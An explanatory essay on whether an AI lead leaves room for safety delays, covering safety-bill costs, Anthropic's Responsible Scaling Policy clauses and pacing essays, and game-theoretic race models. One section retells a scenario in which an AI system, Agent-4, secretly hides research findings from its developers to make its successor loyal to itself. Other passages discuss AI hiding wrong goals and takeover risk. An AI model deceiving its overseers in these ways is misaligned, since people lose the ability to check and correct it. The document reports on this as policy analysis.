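Most safety rules under debate would use up almost none of this lead. Scott Alexander's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, examines the main American bills of 2025, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These bills would require the largest companies to disclose their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

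Alexander estimated that such testing might cost a large company $25 million. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add about a thousandth to that. People who worked in AI laboratories told him the real burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of about 1 percent of training costs. He allowed another 1 percent for outside audits and ways to verify the location of chips, which he thought were the next likely demands.

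Alexander estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, and that this advantage amounted to a lead of one to two years. Safety rules that added 2 percent to costs would reduce the advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times, which on his scale would shorten the lead by three to six days.

Selling chips to China would shrink the lead far more. Alexander cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if the government allowed sales of advanced chips. Going from 10 times to twice as much would mean losing roughly eight to seventeen months on the same scale, although the loss would take a while to appear because the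 projections cover only new chips.

Some of the rules might even lengthen the lead. Requirements to secure data centers make it harder for Chinese spies to steal models, and tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle.

Alexander conceded that his figures could be too low by a factor of ten, and that ten such rules together might decide a close race. Ten rules that each added 10 percent would double the cost of training, equivalent to about four to seven months of lead. A bigger gap in the estimate is that the 1 or 2 percent mainly covers finding out whether a model is dangerous. If it is, the company may have to stop and fix it, which could take months. A country might need a lead to allow for this kind of delay.

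### A scenario in which the leader spends everything

The AI Futures Project describes such a delay. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. They want to stop using it until they know more, but the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down.

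OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, giving it five times as much expertise on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The researchers ask separate copies of Agent-4 the same questions and get contradictory answers. They eventually find that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries about how AI systems work, so that it can make its successor loyal to itself. They shut it down and build a replacement, Safer-1, that reasons in plain English so that people can check what it is planning. Safer-1 still has the wrong goals, but it can't do much to pursue them without someone noticing.

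Safer-1 is also much less capable than Agent-4. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The formula (L − R) / g leaves out this loss because it holds the leader's capability constant. A leader that has to abandon its best system loses part of its lead before the follower makes any progress.

By December OpenBrain's two-month lead is gone, having allowed about two months of safety work. But OpenBrain has a way to pull ahead again, because in November the president forced the five next-largest American AI companies to sell it most of their computing power. This raised its share of the world's total from 20 to 50 percent and gave it five times as much as DeepCent.

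In the scenario's other ending, the committee keeps going. By the time DeepCent is three months behind, China is offering unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them. Their AI later kills almost everyone. The two endings start from the same lead, so the difference comes from whether the people in charge choose to use it for safety.

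The AI Futures Project does not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. It first wrote the race ending, which it found most plausible, and then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. MIRI is a research institute that is very pessimistic about controlling superintelligence. Its *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the race the only realistic path in the scenario and says the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". A lot does go right in two months, as the researchers catch the system lying, understand what it was hiding and build a safer one on the first attempt.

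### What the time would be for

Greenblatt's plans rank possible futures by the time and political support available for safety work. Plan D ranks below Plans A, B and C and is close to the present situation, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A, according to *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by the head of a think tank. He has since estimated a smaller reduction in risk between the two plans. These are one researcher's judgments, and some of the difference comes from governments enforcing known precautions rather than from the extra time.

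His plan with Larsen covers Plan C, in which a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead. The nearest competitor may well be another American company. If so, the leading company has less time than the country does, unless the government also slows its domestic rivals. Amodei told ChinaTalk that one law can bind every American laboratory, while nothing similar binds the United States and China.

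Greenblatt and Larsen would normally have the leading company continue development after danger appears, then use its lead to pause once AI systems were capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research. The later the pause, the more safety work the AI can do during it, although the company runs some risk of losing control before then. During the pause, researchers would try to make the systems trustworthy enough to manage the development of their own successors. They would also use AI to gain more time, for example by building better tools for verifying an international agreement or by demonstrating the risks to governments.

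The pause would use up most of the lead. The company would keep the rest because the AI systems, once in charge, would also need time to proceed carefully, so the reserve would serve safety as well as protect against the rival. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the plan's most likely outcome.

Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough. An AI system that knows it has the wrong goals may hide them until it no longer needs to, so its developers can't just wait for failures and fix them. He also expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to repeat some training from the beginning. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he said the work would probably take more than a year, and that even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did it. He thought a few years might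 be enough with many trustworthy AI researchers working at 100 times human speed.

If alignment takes a few months, a country with a moderate lead can take that time without its rival slowing down too, but if it takes many years, no plausible lead is long enough. A ten-year delay requires a lead of more than ten years if the follower keeps its normal pace. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, spoke of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so", and so the group turned to restraint that the rival matches. In *AI 2040*, the plan it recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group puts the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe if it did.

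## What have AI companies promised to do when ahead?

Some AI companies have stated when they would slow down in the safety policies they publish for their most capable models. Anthropic's conditions are the most detailed. Since February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, has contained both a lead condition and a form of matching condition. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to hold back regardless of what other companies did.

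### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 and built it on if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy a model only if its abilities were well short of the danger thresholds or the stricter safeguards were already in place. The change log of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the old rule as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to wait, even if a rival overtook it.

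Anthropic's promise was never quite as firm as it could seem. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the new policy posted on the day of its release, points out that Anthropic could always revise its rules. The company had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The writer concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitments were binding.

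Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in a post announcing version 3.0. First, it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Second, the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, some of the safeguards Anthropic would eventually need looked impossible for one company to provide. RAND had concluded that security good enough to stop the world's most capable hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

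These reasons rested on the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It had so far managed to introduce all the safeguards its policy required without an unreasonable burden, and it gave up the promise because of a burden it expected to face later.

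That timing is the main weakness in Anthropic's case, since a promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organized a November 2026 statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", cited the dropped promise, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic answers that it could have formally kept the promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, and that this would have been worse.

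Another objection is that a careful company may not need to stay in front. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices because customers and job candidates value them. He concedes in a footnote to his November essay that this still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz picked up on this concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argued that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that this is a bad bargain if even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

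### Two clauses in Appendix A

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. The two main clauses kept the same wording through version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

| | "Anthropic in the lead" | "Competitors have strong safety measures" |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and no competitor will soon have one | Every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk |
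| Evidence | "Clear evidence" about what competitors will soon build | "Strong evidence" about all of those competitors' precautions |
| Duty | Delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that Anthropic has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall level of risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
| Exit | Anthropic has made the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic has caught up on safety |

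The first clause is a lead condition that requires Anthropic to slow down when it is ahead, rather than just permitting it to. The reserve is the smallest lead that Anthropic would still call significant, and the company has not put a number on it. The lead must be over every other company, including American ones.

Anthropic would have trouble making the required argument. Its recommendations for models this capable call for a strong case that nobody, including Anthropic's chief executive or a state-backed team that stole the model, could use it to cause a catastrophe. The company would also have to show that the model was unlikely to cause one on its own. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these standards by itself. A delay under the clause might therefore end because Anthropic had lost its lead, before the safety work was finished.

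The second clause is a matching condition based on safety rather than speed. Anthropic would have to delay only if its precautions were worse than a competitor's, and the competitor could have excellent precautions without ever having slowed down. If two companies had this clause, each would have to be as careful as the other once the other had shown that it was careful enough, but they would not necessarily slow down together.

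Neither clause requires Anthropic to delay if a careless competitor is one month behind, because Anthropic does not have a clear lead and not every competitor has strong safety measures. This is the case that worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy, and the kind of close race that its *2028* paper describes as dangerous. A third clause would still apply if a competitor had a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic would then make a "significant effort" to match it, but would not have to delay anything.

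Uncertainty also makes delay less likely. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies and will have to use its judgment. Under the lead clause, the duty to delay begins only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant. A more cautious company would start delaying when it believed its lead was significant and stop only when it had clear evidence that a rival was catching up.

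In April 2026 Anthropic added, as what it described as a clarification, that even when no clause applied it might hold back and "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This allows Anthropic to be cautious in a close race, which the clauses don't cover, but does not oblige it to be.

### Who decides whether Anthropic is ahead?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each risk assessment and on any development plans that follow from it. The officer also settles questions about what the policy means. The two then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The board and the trust have to approve the decision only if it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other companies already create.

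If a risk report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, at least one outside reviewer must see the full version and comment publicly. The reviewer can disagree with Anthropic but can't order a delay. The board can change the clauses after consulting the trust, as long as Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

Anthropic also decides whether a model is highly capable. Under the policy, this means that the model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, which can happen in two ways. AI could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress could double for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with AI doing the research, so that one year brings as much progress as two years used to. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each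 triple every year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic amended the documents for its stock market listing to announce that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, but the filing did not specify which models or when they would arrive. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain about this.

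Others thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold sooner. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July were already past it. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from figures in Anthropic's private report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic was already past the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the private evidence.

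The lead clause is triggered when a highly capable model is imminent and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Outsiders have little way to check the second condition. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible way to protect a lead, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how large the lead is and whether the clause requires Anthropic to delay.

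Anthropic, too, might not notice a major acceleration until afterwards, as it warned in its first filing, in October. A week later it added that this had happened to it before.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first policy. Their 2025 versions addressed what to do about careless competitors, but neither company made a special promise to slow down when ahead.

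In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a dangerously capable system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that some precautions do much less good unless the whole industry takes them, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

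OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's old policy, which required caution by default but allowed an exception if a rival was careless. Appendix A requires Anthropic to delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or very careful. The difference matters most when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI would then have to keep its safeguards, while Appendix A would not require Anthropic to delay.

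### The pacing letter and the September essay

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that laboratory employees signed in July 2026, according to headlines collected by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The signers did not promise to slow down, either when ahead or if rivals did the same, but they asked for tools that companies and countries would need to check on each other if each slowed only when its rivals did.

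Days earlier, almost every major technology company had signed a different letter, led by Nvidia and Microsoft, urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. OpenAI joined after a short delay, and Anthropic did not sign. Open models tend to shorten the front-runner's lead because followers can build on them.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the general request into a three-step plan. First, every frontier company would accept embedded evaluators, a team from an outside organization such as METR with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

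Anthropic committed on its own to working with embedded evaluators and asked governments to require other companies to do the same. This step makes later promises easier to check, because evaluators inside several companies could tell whether each was keeping to a shared limit, but it does not slow anyone down. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators, and the White House had backed similar steps for the industry in a set of voluntary commitments it called the Accord on Super Intelligence.

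The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This is a matching condition among those companies but closer to a lead condition toward China, because Amodei wanted the democracies to slow down only as much as their lead allowed. He warned that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The third step, coordination with China and other authoritarian governments, is a matching condition that depends on verification.

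Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023, when others first called for one. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so he thought researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer, just as experiments on bacteria would reveal little about human psychology. By 2026, in his view, models had become a "gold mine" for safety research. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. On this view, a country or company that slows down too early uses up its lead for little benefit, but if it waits too long, a catastrophe may come first.

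Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX later endorsed the essay, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). In October, Anthropic added to its safety roadmap the goal of producing a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

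### The six-week delay

On November 30, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down. It had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

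Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it would not use that model for research on improving future ones. It had stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay that carried through to the finished model would use up half of its lead.

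Amodei once told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the release of its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. That delay was longer than the 2026 one but affected only the release of a finished model, while the 2026 delay also holds up the building of a new one.

The new delay does not look like a use of Appendix A. Amodei presented it as proactive, not a response to any incident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes his aim of holding the company to a "higher standard of safety". Nolan's account of the announcement does not mention the appendix. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic would also struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. A delay under the lead clause would end when Anthropic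 made its safety case or lost its lead, but this one had a provisional end date. It fits better with the sentence Anthropic added in April about pausing in other cases.

Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its rivals or claiming a secure lead. This is close to the unconditional restraint that Carlsmith describes, although six weeks is short enough that Anthropic could reasonably hope to stay near the front. In the same essay, Amodei made a much larger promise, with no condition about competitors and no test for when it would apply. He said he believed AI could be built safely, but "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

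Amodei wanted Congress to pass a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators across the industry, and limiting how quickly companies could use AI to build better AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic's own trial period is 14 days, though the company may lengthen it. For now, the difference gives a rough idea of how much longer Anthropic would wait if its American competitors had to do the same.

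Under such a law, American companies would match one another's restraint while the country relied on its lead over China. Mowshowitz, who agreed with this part of the essay, summarized Amodei as saying that the United States had enough of an advantage that it could take reasonable precautions, and that it had other ways to hold China back.

Rivals showed little sign at first of following Anthropic voluntarily. Constantin reported that, the day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Two days after the announcement, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI also wanted to pace its development. Nolan's report describes no similar delay at another company, but it appeared on the morning of the announcement, before rivals had much time to respond. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Investors may not have expected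 a six-week delay to cost the company much, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

### The December 6 post

Six days later, Amodei wrote on X that the American AI industry should not pause on its own. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. He thought such a freeze could give researchers at least the extra year or two he had hoped for in September. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try".

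This is the matching condition, and it is similar to what Anthropic said in June about a global pause. It is harder to reconcile with the November essay, in which Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A verifiable freeze that included China would address his worry about authoritarian states developing powerful AI first, but it would still delay the benefits of AI, which was another of his objections. He also doubted that an agreement to halt would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

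Amodei thought a general slowdown was more realistic. The democracies would regulate their own companies and protect their lead over China with export controls and limits on distillation. China would restrict its own AI because the technology could threaten the Communist Party's rule, much as Tegmark expected both governments to slow down for reasons of their own. Neither side would be following the matching condition, since the Americans would be relying on their lead and China would not be responding to American restraint.

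## What do formal models of races predict about a leader's caution?

A promise to slow down when ahead is easier to keep if slowing down is also in the leader's interest. Game theorists have studied when this is the case, using simplified races in which each side weighs the benefit of winning against the danger of hurrying. Most of their models support the basic idea behind the lead condition, that a large enough lead leaves room for caution. How much room depends on how hostile the two sides are and on what the follower does when the leader slows.

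### How much caution can a leader afford?

The simplest model comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

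Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its own AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore undercuts the leader whenever

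s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e.

The leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Halving the enmity therefore raises safety as much as doubling the lead. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. If enmity is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

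The model measures the lead in the same units as safety, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what complete safety requires, or two months if complete safety takes ten. At an enmity of 1, the leader can spend only those two months on precautions, which matches the delay formula (L − R)/g with no reserve and a follower moving at its normal pace. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can spend four months, because the follower takes precautions too. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the follower's strategy for this case, which has it spend two months on them. A less hostile follower holds back in this way because it would rather lose to a careful leader than win with a dangerous AI.

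A country can therefore widen its lead and end up less safe. If its lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3, but its efforts to get ahead raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the level of safety it can maintain without falling behind drops from 0.4 to 0.375.

The formula assumes that each team chooses its safety level once, that both know the exact size of the lead, and that the team with the higher score always wins. A real leader could misjudge its lead or lose to a luckier rival.

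### More rivals and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when nobody has yet learned who is ahead. They drew each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that differences in capability matter more than the time teams save by skipping precautions. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1:

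| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. When teams know one another's capabilities, the danger rises because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

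The newer model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) suggests another reason to worry about crowded races. Firms in the model divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and disaster becomes more likely if one of them reaches AGI. In a large enough market, firms keep racing even though they would expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

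More surprisingly, information about capability can make a race more dangerous. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race, so they cut fewer. Teams that discover they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut more. This complicates restraint tied to a lead, because a state has to know it is ahead before it can slow down for that reason. But a team that learns it has a large lead can be very safe.

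Better information can also reduce risk in this model when enmity and µ are both low. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 73 percent if both teams' capabilities are public and 82 percent if each team knows only its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness helps in a wider range of cases. They added luck to the model, so a better score raises a team's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. The size of the advantage depends on what they call the decisiveness of the race. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 60 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 2 and 88 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting a few corners is more likely to change who wins. Public information is safer than private information except in highly decisive races. In one of their examples, private information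 becomes safer above a decisiveness of about 6.

In formal models of races, decisiveness is how much extra effort improves a competitor's chance of winning. It is likely to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and higher once researchers can predict what more effort will achieve. The atomic bomb is an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and they spent heavily to finish it. AI companies that can predict the gains from a larger training run are closer to this later stage, where learning that a rival is close does the most harm.

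Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster. Both sides are then less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. This version is probably closer to the AI race, where a careful American laboratory would not make a careless Chinese one safe. The model treats capability as fixed, so neither country can respond to a rival's lead by investing more.

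### When a follower gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead never makes the leader less safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a larger lead can still make the race as a whole more dangerous, because a follower that expects to lose may take a desperate risk.

In one model, two states gradually learn about a technology and choose in each period whether to deploy it or wait. Using the most powerful version it can build improves a state's chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster.

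A simplified version shows why the follower might gamble. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. Deploying now gives it a chance w of winning and a chance d of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses anyway. Gambling pays when

e(w + d) > d.

If the follower has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, it gambles when enmity is above 0.25. If its chance of winning is only 5 percent and the risk of disaster is the same, it gambles only when enmity is above 0.67. The most dangerous follower is therefore hostile and behind, but still capable enough to have a real chance of winning.

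In the full model, a hostile and capable follower may become more careful if it catches up, because it can then achieve the same performance with a technology it understands better. A tie is then safer than a gap between the two states. If the follower is less hostile or less capable, it waits while it is behind, and the danger rises when it catches up. When enmity and the follower's chances are both low enough, neither state deploys the technology until it is completely safe.

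This is a problem for anyone who wants a moderate lead over a hostile and capable rival, as the United States might have over China. In the model, it would be safer to have either a lead so large that the rival gives up or no lead at all. Stafford and colleagues warn against using the model as a general reason to help one side or hold back the other. They think that reducing hostility may work better, which never increases the risk in their model.

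Safety research can also backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states hold back while one is ahead if deploying their most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both deploy it at once. A leader that used its lead to reduce the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Larger reductions would eventually make the race safer again.

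Stafford and colleagues fix the speed of research and allow only three levels of knowledge. They also focus on the least dangerous way the two states could play, so real states might act more dangerously. Because research costs nothing in the model, a follower never has to decide whether staying in the race is worth the expense.

### Do followers give up and leaders relax?

Economists have modeled patent races, in which the first company to make an invention gets the exclusive right to it. Fudenberg and three co-authors in 1983, and Harris and Vickers in 1985 and 1987, modeled firms that watch and respond to each other's progress. They examined how falling behind can discourage a firm and how a firm might leapfrog the leader. If a patent is worth $100 million and staying in the race costs another $30 million, a follower should quit once its chance of winning falls below 30 percent, which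 leaves the leader without a rival. If the follower could leapfrog the leader with one breakthrough, both have more reason to keep going.

A government may be much harder to discourage than a company, because it can spend more and may see losing as a threat to its survival rather than a missed profit. Patent races also don't carry the risk of a shared disaster, which would give a leader a reason to stop.

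*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds the risk of disaster to a race between two firms. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does, but every advance makes a catastrophe more likely. Each firm decides when to stop for good. In one numerical example, two evenly matched firms that can observe each other may continue until the rate of disaster reaches 0.80 per unit of time, while a firm whose rival never advanced from its starting point would stop at about 0.43. That leader is more cautious, but its lead is extreme, and it still accepts considerable danger because it profits from better technology even without a competitor.

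*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a leader no reason to slow down. In its model of an arms race, a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Each additional unit of capability adds the same amount of security, however far ahead the country is, so pausing always makes it less secure. This result depends on the formula, which omits the risk of an AI disaster. A government that thinks it is already far enough ahead, or fears its own systems, would behave differently from the model's prediction.

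*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with language models in a laboratory game about companies developing AI. A company that plays safe moves forward one step per round and pays a cost. An unsafe company moves one and a half steps but becomes more likely to suffer a setback. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The company furthest ahead at the end gets the prize. A company two steps ahead could play safe for four rounds before an unsafe rival drew level.

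People played in more varied ways than the language models, which tended toward extreme policies, so simulations that use language models to represent governments could be misleading. In the game, each company's risky choices endanger only itself, unlike in the feared AI race.

### Does a leader need to expect matching later?

A leader that slows down also has to consider what happens when the follower catches up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. The firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle.

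In one example, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. The leader is 0.1 units ahead and exactly at the limit of what is safe. If it slows to the pace of safety research while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader is willing to slow down if the rival will then slow down too. If the rival would keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448, so the leader races.

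The example has a danger level of 0.9, on a measure that summarizes how risky it is to keep racing. With the same profits and speed of safety research, the outcomes are:

- Below 0.5, racing is stable and the two firms can't sustain a joint slowdown.
- Between 0.5 and 1.0, they may either race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 1.0, a leader gains by slowing down at least briefly, even if its rival will always race.

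The leader has a reason to slow down without expecting anything in return only in the most dangerous case. In the middle range of danger, it will give up its lead only if it expects the follower to show restraint after catching up, so restraint tied to a lead works there only if the rival will later match it.

The leader may also prefer to race if capability is already far beyond what is safe, because safety research would take a long time to catch up and the existing technology would remain dangerous in the meantime. The model assumes that safety research moves at the same rate whatever the firms do, whereas a real leader could move staff and computing power into it. It also assumes that the firms care only about their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if the firms cared about the harm a disaster did to everyone else.

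### When can matching sustain itself?

Two rivals that would each gain by racing alone may still cooperate if they face the same choice repeatedly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, T is the payoff from racing while the rival holds back, R is the payoff from mutual restraint, and P is the payoff from mutual racing. Suppose each country slows down as long as the other does and races forever after the first breach. Each also values a payoff next year at δ times the same payoff this year, where δ is between 0 and 1.

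A country that cooperates forever gets R/(1 − δ). A country that cheats gets T once and P in every later year, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If the two countries face Gan's choice every year, his payoffs of T = 3.2, R = 2.5 and P = 1.0 give a threshold of 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. A country should then keep to the agreement if it values next year at least about a third as much as this year. In a stag hunt, T is less than R, so neither country has a reason to cheat.

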